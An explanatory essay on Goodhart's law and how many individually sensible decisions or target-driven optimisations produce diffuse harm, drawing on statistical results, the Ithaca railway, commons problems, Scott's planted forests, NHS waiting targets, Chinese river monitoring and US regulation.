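The trade-off can be too weak to notice in individual proposals. Suppose the visible effects of possible policies average zero with a standard deviation of 0.65, the hidden effects average zero with a standard deviation of 3, and each extra unit of visible gain comes with an average hidden loss of 1.2. The correlation is only about −0.26, so many proposals do well or badly on both counts. A government that always picks the proposal with the largest visible gain out of ten will get an average visible gain of 1 and an average hidden loss of 1.2. Doing this 400 times produces the expected total of −80 above. An auditor who examined a random sample of all the proposals, rather than the chosen ones, would correctly report that their hidden effects averaged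 about zero.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the true value and the error follow bell curves, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the true value as long as it varies more than the error does, even if the two are correlated. The government in this example just misses this condition, because the standard deviation is 3 for its errors and about 2.9 for the proposals' overall value.

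*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, and a single programme can easily suffer from all of them. The optimizer's curse is a regressional effect, which occurs because picking high scores also picks lucky errors. An extremal effect occurs when a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at extreme scores. A causal effect occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. For example, pleasant streets may have many cafés, but subsidising cafés might not make a street pleasant. An adversarial effect occurs when other people learn what the measure is and exploit it, as when a developer narrows a pavement to pass a traffic test.

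### Errors that are occasionally enormous

Even when errors are independent of true values, very strict selection can undo its own benefits if a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how this depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve.

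To see why the tail matters, suppose that proposals have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the government adopts any proposal whose score exceeds some pass mark. If the pass mark is 10, even a proposal worth 1 needs an error above 9 to pass, and a worthless one needs an error above 10. How much likelier the better proposal is to pass therefore depends on how much rarer the larger errors are. The table shows how many times likelier a proposal worth 1 is to pass than a worthless one.

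| Pass mark | Bell-curve errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The bell-curve errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the exponential errors have a mean of 1. The power-law errors have a heavy tail, with the chance of an error above a given size inversely proportional to that size raised to the power 2.5.

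When errors follow a bell curve, raising the pass mark selects more and more strongly for good proposals. Among the highest-scoring proposals, the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero, but their average true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart.

With exponential errors, a good proposal has the same advantage at every pass mark above 1, so the average true value of adopted proposals stops rising at about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for proposals chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect because stricter selection brings no further benefit but does no harm.

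With power-law errors, the average true value rises at first. It then falls back towards 0.5, because a worthless proposal with a huge error passes almost as easily as a good one. This is a strong Goodhart effect, in which further selection makes things worse. The result is still no worse than choosing at random, so a government would lose what it had gained by selecting carefully, but would suffer harm only if a random proposal was worse than doing nothing.

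El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from cases like this one. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting anything narrower than the top 49 per cent may be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. By this rule, most exams and grant competitions may be counterproductive. But the rule depends heavily on the true values having an upper limit. When they gave the true values a power-law tail as well, though a thinner one than the errors had, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million. When the true values had the heavier tail, the measure became an excellent guide at the extremes. If a few policies are enormously valuable, as vaccination may be, searching hard for high scores could be well worth the errors.

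### When large errors go with bad outcomes

The results can be much worse if the errors depend on the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have heavier tails for worse proposals. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected proposals falls without limit. An analyst who checked only that the errors averaged zero at every level would not detect this problem.

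A heavier tail does not always make things worse, though. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the lowest possible true value is zero and large errors tend to come with low true values. At high pass marks, doubling the pass mark cuts the average true value to about a quarter with one power-law tail, and to about a sixteenth with a certain lighter one. How errors relate to true values can therefore matter as much as how often large errors occur.

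El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a service that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best algorithm had a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the one that scored highest on the measure had only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a measure can correlate well with true satisfaction overall and still be useless for choosing among the top-scoring algorithms.

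*Take Goodhart Seriously* goes further and argues that the strong effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, because the gap between the proxy and what people want can grow in many directions. It acknowledges that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions and nobody can observe the relevant tails in advance. These points support caution about extreme optimisation, but they don't establish how common the strong effect is.

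Pooling is also less reassuring when losses have heavy tails. Suppose that 999 policies in 1,000 have no hidden effect and the other one has a hidden loss of 1,200. The average is again −1.2. But a government that adopts 400 such policies has a 67 per cent chance of avoiding the harmful kind altogether, in which case its records will correctly show a gain of 400 and no hidden losses. If it does adopt a harmful one, its net result is −800 or worse. Almost all of the harm then comes from a single decision rather than from many small losses adding up, and an average of past results is a much poorer guide to this kind of danger.

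## How can many sensible decisions produce a result nobody would choose?

A government that adopts 400 policies can at least add up their effects. Often, though, thousands of people each make a few decisions, and nobody is responsible for the total. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described one way this can go wrong, which he called the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway in Ithaca, New York.

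### The Ithaca railway

Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes a slow, uncomfortable train that was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weathers. Many people went by car, plane or bus when they could. The railway did not earn enough to continue the service and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers.

Each traveller decided only how to make one trip. The railway then made an all-or-nothing decision about whether to keep running trains, based on the tickets it had sold. Nobody asked the people of Ithaca whether they wanted a railway. Kahn argued more generally that if a hundred consumers each choose a small option, and the market responds with a large change, those consumers might not have voted for the large change. They can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

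Part of the problem is that ticket sales leave out the value of keeping an option open. Suppose a train line costs $500,000 a year to run, and 20,000 residents each take it twice a year at $5 a trip, so it earns $200,000. Each resident would pay up to $40 a year to keep the line, mostly to be sure of a train when the roads are icy. The line is therefore worth $800,000 a year to the town, but it still closes because fares don't cover its costs. A resident who took ten extra trips to save it would cover only 0.01 per cent of those costs.

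Small decisions also change the options people have later. Kahn, in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, describes how American railways found it harder to attract capital and good managers as passengers left. The service got worse, which gave the remaining passengers more reason to drive or fly. Even if the roads became congested, people might still prefer their cars as long as the trains deteriorated faster than the roads did. By the end, hardly anyone wants to take the train, but that is weak evidence of whether people would have preferred a town with good trains.

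It is less clear that closing the Ithaca line was a mistake. Kahn suggested that residents ask themselves how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If they would pledge more than they had been spending, ticket sales understated the railway's value. Kahn found that he would pledge more, but one person's answer is weak evidence about a whole town. The pledges would also have to cover the cost of the trains. If the residents in the example would pay only $20 a year each, the line would be worth $400,000 a year, and closing it would be right even if everyone was sorry to lose it.

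The same doubt applies to Kahn's story of a being from outer space who offers people a vehicle with the power of 200 horses in exchange for 40,000 lives a year. People might have refused the car on those terms, but they might have accepted it.

### Marshes, wells and acid rain

The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through hundreds of decisions to convert small tracts. Nobody planned the overall loss, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked.

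The Florida Everglades, a vast wetland, suffered from separate decisions to add one more drainage canal, road, retirement village or well for Miami's drinking water. Together, these additions reduced the flow of water into the national park, worsened droughts and encouraged unnaturally hot fires. Odum's other examples include the loss of prime farmland and increasingly severe acid rain.

These cases have different causes. Large decisions as well as small ones damaged the Everglades. In 1948, for example, the US Congress authorised a huge federal project of canals and levees there. The travellers in Ithaca lost their own trains, so a vote among them might have saved the line. Acid rain is largely an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the decision. The owners of a coal-fired power station may lose nothing when acid rain damages a lake hundreds of miles away, so a vote among such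 owners might well favour more pollution.

Odum proposed strengthening the upper levels of environmental decision-making, such as the federal Environmental Protection Agency, and training scientists and planners to consider whole systems. He was not optimistic, because such agencies are slowed by their own bureaucracy and leave decisions to lower levels by default, and politicians find it much easier to decide about one tract of land than to adopt a plan for a region.

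### Sharing a lake

Ithaca lost its trains because people used them too little. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a different problem, in which people ruin a shared resource by using it too much. He called it the tragedy of the commons. A commons is a resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, that is hard to keep people out of and where each person's use leaves less for others. A herder who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain, while all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing.

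Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* discusses an example from the writer Scott Alexander. A lake has 1,000 fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm without a filter pollutes the lake, which costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month.

| Other farms with filters | Owner's profit with a filter | Owner's profit without one |
|---|---|---|
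| 999 | $700 | $999 |
| 500 | $201 | $500 |
| 0 | −$299 | $0 |

An owner earns $299 more without a filter, whatever the others do. If all the owners go without filters, they earn nothing, although each could have earned $700 if they had all used them. Owners may understand this and still pollute, because a filter saves its owner only $1 and saves the other farms a total of $999.

Nintil thinks Alexander is too pessimistic, and suggests that it may be enough to assume people are 95 per cent selfish rather than completely selfish. If that means valuing someone else's dollar at five cents, it is not enough here, because the filter would be worth only about $51 to its owner. Owners would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents to make the filter worth buying.

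Nintil makes a stronger point, that people usually deal with one another repeatedly. If 301 farms agreed to use filters, each would be $1 a month better off than if no farm used them, even if the other 699 kept polluting. Each member would still be tempted to leave, but might stay if leaving would make the agreement collapse.

### When restraint puts people out of business

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes a harsher process, named after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. When competitors are all trying to get more of one thing, somebody finds a way to get more of it by sacrificing some other value. Those who take the opportunity prosper, and those who refuse die out. In the end, the sacrificed value is gone and everyone's relative position is about the same as before.

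For example, ten haulage firms might all give their drivers an extra hour of rest, which adds 5 per cent to costs. One firm drops the extra hour, cuts its prices and attracts the others' customers. The other firms must copy it or close. Eventually each has roughly its old share of the market, and no driver has the extra hour. Customers pay less, which is a real benefit and should be weighed against the drivers' loss.

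A fish farmer who keeps using a filter while one neighbour cheats still earns $699 and stays in business, but a haulage firm that keeps the rest hour may not survive, so it makes little difference whether most owners care about their drivers. Competition then works as an optimiser even though nobody directs it, and it can gradually eliminate anything that does not help a firm survive.

How far this goes depends on how much slack the firms have. Alexander acknowledges that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and coordination all hold the process back. A haulage firm with healthy profits can afford to keep the rest hour, and it has a reason to, because exhausted drivers crash lorries. Nintil adds that perfect competition does not exist in practice, and that a company that demands harder work will run out of willing workers unless it offers something in return. Rivals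 can also agree to stop competing, as PayPal and X.com did when they merged in 2000. Before that, many people at PayPal had worked 100-hour weeks to defeat X.com.

These protections are weaker when buyers can't see what a firm has given up. MacIver imagines a shopper choosing between internet-connected light bulbs at £15 and £20. The extra £5 pays for security and decent working conditions, but the bulbs look the same, so the shopper buys the cheaper one. People make hundreds of small decisions a day and cannot investigate them all.

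### When prices do the adding up

Millions of separate decisions often combine very well. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less of it or switch to substitutes, though nobody orders them to and almost none of them need to know what happened.

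Hayek argued that a central planner could not do this as well, because much of the relevant knowledge is local and temporary, such as which machine is idle or which ship has an empty hold. Official statistics lump these details together.

Prices work here because the buyer of a tonne of tin has to pay roughly what it is worth to the next person who wants it. The fish farmers pay nothing for dirtying the lake, and when the travellers in Ithaca drove, they paid nothing towards keeping the trains available. Sometimes a charge can supply the missing price. If each farm without a filter had to pay $300 a month, every owner would do better by installing one.

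Kahn did not turn against markets. He led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, in 1977 and 1978. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, credits him more than anyone else with the cheap fares that followed deregulation, in *Alfred Kahn, 1917-2010*. Kahn wrote in *Applying Economics to an Imperfect World* that efficiency requires prices to equal marginal social cost, which is what it costs society to supply one more unit. This fits his worry about the railway, where fares did not reflect everything people valued. *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917-2010*, an academic account of his work, explains that he was interested in the best policy available when both markets and regulators are imperfect.

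### Communities that make their own rules

Hardin's argument persuaded many people that governments had to impose rules on commons from outside. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users often make rules themselves. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies and analysed 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of coastal fishers. Governments managed none of the fishing groups, but 33 of the groups had their own rules about who could fish and how. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a higher proportion than of those run by governments. Research in Nepal, which eventually covered 229 irrigation systems, also found that the farmers' systems generally did better. They tended to produce more rice, distribute water more fairly and stay in better repair.

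In laboratory experiments, each member of a group of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group earned most by putting 36 tokens into the resource. Self-interested players would in theory put in 64, and players who could not communicate put in even more. Players who could talk face to face earned much more, although nothing enforced their promises. Groups that talked and chose to set up their own system of fines earned 90 per cent of the best possible return.

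The communities that lasted had a kind of authority. They typically had clear boundaries, rules that most users could help to change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started low and rose for repeat offenders. It also helped if the government recognised the users' right to make rules.

These case studies show that self-government can work, but not how often it does, because they are not a random sample of the world's commons. Ostrom acknowledged that many groups fail, and that the gloomy predictions are fairly accurate when people do not know one another and cannot communicate.

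### When a higher authority does worse

Giving a decision to someone with a wider view does not guarantee a better decision. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. In five villages, they could discuss their choices. In five others, the researchers imposed a limit set at the best level for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the limit harvested more than those who could talk. Ostrom's colleagues also compared 76 legally protected forests with 87 others and found no statistical difference in density, although governments may have chosen to protect forests that were already in trouble.

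A central authority also spreads its mistakes more widely. A national agency that undervalues marshes will do so in every town at once, just as one faulty traffic forecast can distort the plans for hundreds of road schemes. Kahn recognised that markets never present some big choices and only governments can offer them to voters, but that special interests and lack of foresight often keep the right choices off the ballot.

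The best level for a decision therefore depends on who is harmed, whether those people can reach and enforce an agreement, and whether the decision-maker counts what the small decisions left out. In the Ithaca example, the people who would lose the trains all live in one area, so they could vote on a levy of $15 a year each, which would cover the line's losses and leave every resident better off. A thousand fish farmers around one lake could pay someone to check the filters. The hauliers would find an agreement harder to maintain, because a new firm could undercut them. A rule on rest would have to bind every firm that could compete for the same customers.

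Controlling acid rain requires an authority that covers both the power stations and the lakes downwind. The authority must also take the damage to the lakes into account in its decisions. If its only objective were cheap electricity, its wider reach could lead to more coal being burned in more places.

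## When do governments cause this kind of harm?

National governments have very wide authority, but it isn't obvious that they optimise anything. Most run hospitals, collect taxes, build roads and protect forests through separate departments, which often disagree about what matters.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that states simplify whatever they govern so that officials can count, tax and control it from a distance. He called this making society "legible". Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights help distant officials, but they leave out most of what local people know. Officials who can see only a few quantities will tend to judge policies by them. The Ideas Letter takes a similar point from the historian Theodore Porter, that even governments can't count everything and that deciding what to leave out is a political choice.

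In his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (partly reprinted in *Relevance as Well as Realism*, 2012), Charles Lindblom observed that officials usually compare a few policies close to the existing one and ignore many of the possible consequences. He thought this could work well in a democracy because "almost every interest has its watchdog", so a value that one agency neglects is often a major concern of another. For example, no part of the US government planned the overall distribution of income. It emerged as farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and many others adjusted to one another, and a problem that one of them overlooked became central for another.

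Lindblom admitted that some watchdogs are weak, and that one agency might destroy a value before another could act to protect it. But he thought small steps reduced this danger, since other groups can more easily anticipate a small change and repair any damage. That seems right for a single step, but it is less reassuring about a long series, because a group that would fight a plan to fell 500 trees may not bother to fight the felling of two. Lindblom himself pointed out in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform a situation faster than an occasional large one.

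Officials and outsiders may also see the same step differently. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)* gives the example of urban traffic control, where officials' thinking depends heavily on knowledge of earlier steps that outsiders lack. An engineer who remembers thirty road widenings may see the next one as routine.

The two accounts can be combined. *Incrementalism*, Jonathan Bendor's 2015 review of Lindblom's theory, concludes that muddling through has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but that its main elements are thriving in many applied fields, often alongside optimisation as the rule for choosing between options. An agency can take small steps and still pick the highest-scoring one each time, as the road office does. A whole government is therefore rarely an optimiser, but many of its parts are, especially those with a numerical target and a penalty for missing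 it.

If muddling protects neglected goods, a more capable government might be more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson raises a version of this worry in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias. He suggests that governments used to be limited largely because they ran things badly, which left room for competition to weed out practices that did not work. More capable governments would take over more of life. Societies that directed them towards good goals could do very well, but others would go wrong faster.

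Hanson proposed futarchy as a way to make governments more capable. A government would adopt the policies that betting markets expect to do most for an agreed measure of welfare, which would make it an optimiser almost literally. Hanson worries about whether cultures stay healthy enough to survive, rather than about diffuse harm, and his worry is a conjecture unsupported by measurements. Weak governments also do plenty of damage by failing to supply clean water or catch polluters, but they can do little harm by pursuing targets they can't enforce.

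### A forest planted for timber

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from forests that years of felling had depleted. Scott describes how assistants walked side by side through a plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and hammered a nail of the right colour into each trunk. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so foresters could work out how many trees of each size there were from the nails left over. They then used tables showing how much wood a standard tree of each size contained to calculate how much they could cut each year.

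Later foresters made the forests more like the tables. They cleared mixed woodland and underbrush and planted straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. The new forests were easier to count, manage and fell. The first planting grew very well, and foresters in many other countries copied the method.

Villagers lost out almost immediately, because they had used the old woods for grazing, firewood, food and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the tables. The timber did not decline until the second planting. Because spruce takes about eighty years to mature, a century passed before the problem was clear. Scott cites the forester Richard Plochmann, who reported that output commonly fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

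The first spruce had grown in rich soil that the old mixed forest had built up, but they did not replenish that soil. Clearing the underbrush had also removed many of the insects, birds and mammals that kept the forest healthy, and rows of identical trees were more vulnerable to storms and pests. German foresters later tried to restore some of the lost wildlife by putting up nesting boxes and bringing in ant colonies.

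Timber grows better in good soil, so a forester who maximised timber over two centuries would have had a reason to protect the soil. The villagers would still have lost grazing and firewood, because these uses competed with timber for the same land.

Scott chose his cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how often simplification does harm. He also thought simplification alone was not enough to cause a disaster. The worst cases also involved planners with great confidence in their designs, a state willing to impose those designs by force, and a society too weak to resist.

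### Hospital waits in England

England had elections, newspapers and powerful medical professions when its government set targets for the National Health Service (NHS) in the early 2000s. Patients had been waiting a very long time for treatment. From 2001 the Department of Health rated each NHS organisation, eventually from zero to three stars, on about fifty kinds of target, a few of which counted most. Managers of organisations that did badly risked public shame and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning.

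The reported results were impressive, but inquiries also found evidence of gaming, which means meeting a target in ways that defeat its purpose.

| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Patients leave the emergency department within four hours | The share staying longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
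| Ambulances reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70 per cent by early 2003 | A third of services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes |
| Nobody waits over 12 months for planned admission by March 2003 | Almost nobody in England did, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland | An earlier audit found that nine NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

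Patients' accounts suggest that emergency care improved less than the official figures show. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients were in the department for less than four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said their visit had been that short. Two years earlier, the survey figure had been 69 per cent.

The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe happened at a large hospital with a target for new eye patients. The hospital met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. New and returning patients were presumably competing for the same clinic hours, as the shared-budget model would predict. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Most postponed appointments may have done little damage, which would have made it easy to keep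 postponing them. But a small risk to each of many patients can still cause severe harm to a few, such as those who lost their vision here.

Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures hospitals supplied about themselves. They found that between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed their targets, depending on the study. They also cited research that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

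Later research is more favourable to the targets. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared changes in waits between 1997/98 and 2003/04 in England and Scotland, which had a very similar health service but no comparable penalties for missing targets. The English policy reduced the number of people waiting over six months by about 20 per cent, and those waiting over a year by nearly 60 per cent. They could not detect unintended consequences from these data. In a follow-up, *Incentives and targets in hospital care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) found that waits had fallen without hospitals neglecting less closely monitored care or discharging patients in worse health. They suggested that targets may work where people widely agree that performance has to improve.

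The four-hour target may even have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) estimated its effects from how patients' departures bunched around the four-hour limit. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department, doctors admitted more of them to hospital, and deaths fell by 14 per cent. Shorter waits seem to explain the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do, because the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that mortality fell most where waits fell most and had no relationship with admissions.

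So survival, an unmeasured good, improved along with the measured one. This fits the earlier point that pursuing a neglected good often helps at first. It also makes the eye clinic case harder to interpret, because the same policy blinded some people and probably saved the lives of others, and a fair judgement has to include both effects.

According to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, the government lowered its target for the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. Reducing a wait from 18 months to a year may be much easier than reducing it from six months to 18 weeks, so evidence about the first cut is only a rough guide to the last. A fixed limit also doesn't measure how much longer patients wait once a hospital has missed it, as The King's Fund points out about the four-hour target.

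### Two sides of a monitoring station

River pollution in China shows unusually clearly how officials respond to a measurement. In the 1990s the central government set up monitoring stations along the country's major rivers, choosing sites mainly by the water's depth, speed and width. From 2003 it made the readings important for local officials' promotions. Because rivers flow only one way, a station can detect pollution from a factory just upstream but not from one just downstream.

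*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared polluting firms on either side of the water-quality monitoring stations. Firms just upstream emitted about 57 per cent less organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand, than firms just downstream. Their total factor productivity, the output they got from a given set of inputs, was at least 24 per cent lower. They had installed more treatment equipment, used less water and run their factories for about 200 fewer hours a year.

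Several details suggest that officials' ambitions caused the productivity gap. The gap opened only after 2003, and only in polluting industries. It was large in cities whose top party official was young enough to expect promotion, but small and statistically insignificant elsewhere. It was also larger around automatic stations, whose readings are harder to falsify. Upstream firms paid more in pollution fees than downstream firms, although they polluted less.

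He and colleagues report that average river water quality improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. Earlier research on water pollution suggests that this improvement would reduce deaths or illness from digestive cancers, and they put the implied fall in the cancer rate at 5.8 per cent. The comparison shows that officials regulated downstream firms more leniently than similar firms a few kilometres away, but it doesn't show that the downstream firms polluted more than they had before.

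This makes cleaning up more expensive than necessary. Suppose there are two identical factories, one upstream of a station and one downstream, and cutting pollution by *x* tonnes costs a factory *x*² thousand yuan. Cutting eight tonnes at the upstream factory costs 64,000 yuan, while cutting four tonnes at each would remove just as much for 32,000. But the station registers an eight-tonne cut under the first plan and only a four-tonne cut under the second, so an official who wants promotion will choose the more expensive plan. The extra money doesn't make the water any cleaner for people who live downstream of both factories.

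Adding more stations would solve only part of the problem. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues studied the Yangtze, where regulators concentrated on chemical oxygen demand, so local officials had little reason to make costly efforts to reduce other, more harmful pollutants. Stricter rules in some places also pushed polluting businesses further up the river, where their waste could harm more people downstream.

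He and colleagues estimate that reducing industrial emissions between 2000 and 2007 cost more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial value added. They extrapolated this figure from firms near the stations to polluting industries across the country, and it does not include the benefits of cleaner water. Treatment equipment makes a factory look less productive because the equipment counts as an input but clean water does not count as an output. Judging the policy by productivity alone would therefore leave out the clean water it was meant to protect.

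### When rules pile up

Governments can also do cumulative harm without any overall target. A food agency writes rules about storage, a transport agency about lorries, and a labour agency about working hours. Each agency may have good reasons for its rules, but a small firm that delivers food has to find out about all of them, and no agency is responsible for how long that takes.

Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto tried to estimate the total effect of US federal regulations on economic growth in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2016). They used RegData, a database that counts words and phrases such as "shall", "must" and "may not" in the regulations and estimates which industries each passage affects. They combined these counts with economic data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. In their model, growth comes from firms' investment in innovation. Regulations can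 divert some of that investment, and the losses compound because each year's growth starts from a lower base.

The model implies that the build-up of federal rules since 1980 slowed growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. If regulation had stayed at its 1980 level, the economy would have been about 25 per cent larger in 2012, a difference of roughly $4 trillion, or $13,000 a person.

Such a large estimate needs strong evidence, and counting restrictive words is a crude way to measure regulation. A "must" about the size of a label counts as much as a "must" about arsenic in drinking water. An exemption can add restrictive words while reducing what firms have to do, and the count stays the same if a government stops enforcing a rule. New technology or foreign competition may also lead to more regulation of an industry while affecting its growth in other ways. The model can account for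 some of these differences, but less reliably than an experiment could.

In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used the same database to examine whether more regulated industries had larger falls in the creation of new firms and jobs. They found little sign that regulation explained the decline. This doesn't refute the growth estimate, which concerns a different outcome, but one would expect such a large drag on innovation to have some detectable effect on the formation of new firms.

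The estimate also measures lost output rather than the net value of regulation. GDP does not directly count a life saved by cleaner air. The White House budget office has often estimated the benefits of major federal rules at several times their costs, but it reached those totals by adding up agencies' estimates for separate rules, so Hoehn and Randall's criticism of that method applies here too. Rules seem likely to impose cumulative costs that nobody checks, but it is much less certain that these costs come to a quarter of the economy.

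### Forms that people don't finish

The same process can affect people who need help from the state. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe three kinds of burden that people face when they deal with government. They have to learn what they are entitled to and how to apply. They have to fill in forms, find documents and attend appointments. They also face psychological burdens, such as stress and the humiliation of having to prove that they are poor.

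Each requirement for claiming a benefit may have a sensible purpose, such as checking income, checking residence or confirming that nothing has changed since last year. Suppose a benefit has ten such steps and 95 per cent of eligible people complete each one. An official who reviewed any one step would find that few people dropped out there, but if people drop out independently at each step, only about 60 per cent will receive the benefit.

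The total would be much lower if the same people struggled with every form. In the extreme case, the first form would exclude 5 per cent and the other nine would exclude nobody else. Real programmes probably fall in between. The people who drop out may be those who most need help, because illness, unstable housing and irregular work make paperwork harder. Herd and Moynihan also argue that politicians sometimes create these burdens deliberately, to shrink a programme they don't want to cut openly.

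In 2018, for example, Arkansas began to require some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activities. At first they could report only through a website, which closed at night. About 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed the affected group for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019 and found no significant increase in employment. More than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted appeared to already meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption.

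Supporters of Medicaid work requirements want to encourage work and reserve public money for people who can't support themselves. Those are reasonable goals, but Arkansas could save money by removing people from Medicaid whether or not they were eligible. If the state had judged the policy by how many people left Medicaid, the policy would have looked like a success.

### Removing rules one at a time

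If governments can cause harm by adding rules one by one, they can also cause it by removing them the same way. This is especially likely if officials count the costs each repeal saves but not the protection it removes.

Suppose a food company's products pass through four separate inspections, each of which catches 80 per cent of the contaminated batches that reach it. Each inspection costs £1 million a year, and every 1 per cent of contaminated batches that gets through all four causes £1 million of harm.

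| Inspections left | Contaminated batches that get through | Yearly cost of inspections and harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 per cent | £4.16 million |
| 3 | 0.8 per cent | £3.8 million |
| 2 | 4 per cent | £6 million |
| 1 | 20 per cent | £21 million |
| 0 | 100 per cent | £100 million |

Removing one inspection is worthwhile because it saves £1 million and adds only £640,000 of harm. A reviewer who considered each inspection separately, assuming the other three would remain, would therefore recommend removing every one. Acting on all four recommendations would cost £96 million a year. This is the same baseline error that destroyed the ten parks, except that the small losses here come from cutting costs rather than saving time. The example also shows that people who want to cut rules are sometimes right, because four inspections were too many.

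The US government adopted an objective of this kind in January 2025. Executive Order 14192 required agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. It also required them to bring the total added cost of that year's new rules, minus the savings from repeals, significantly below zero. This regulatory budget counts the costs of complying with rules but not their benefits, although other orders still require agencies to weigh benefits when they assess a major rule.

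Governments can also leave diffuse benefits out of the assessment itself. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on pollution from new gas turbines. Its economic analysis gave the costs to industry in dollars, but the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The agency said that it was still considering people's health, but a benefit described only in words is easy to overlook beside costs in dollars. Fine particles slightly raise the risk of illness for millions of people, so hardly anyone can trace an illness to a particular turbine.

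Neither example shows how much harm the policy has done. Many old rules are obsolete, and some of the repeals will probably be improvements. Regulators can also be one-sided in the opposite direction, since a safety agency may have little reason to count the hours its paperwork takes. But a fast programme of repeals gives Lindblom's watchdogs less time to respond. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that officials planned to use an AI tool to help select about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal rules for removal.

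### How governments can correct themselves

Democratic governments have ways to notice and reverse this kind of harm that recommendation algorithms and haulage firms lack. Voters can remove a government, judges can overrule it, journalists can embarrass it, and later governments can repeal its laws.

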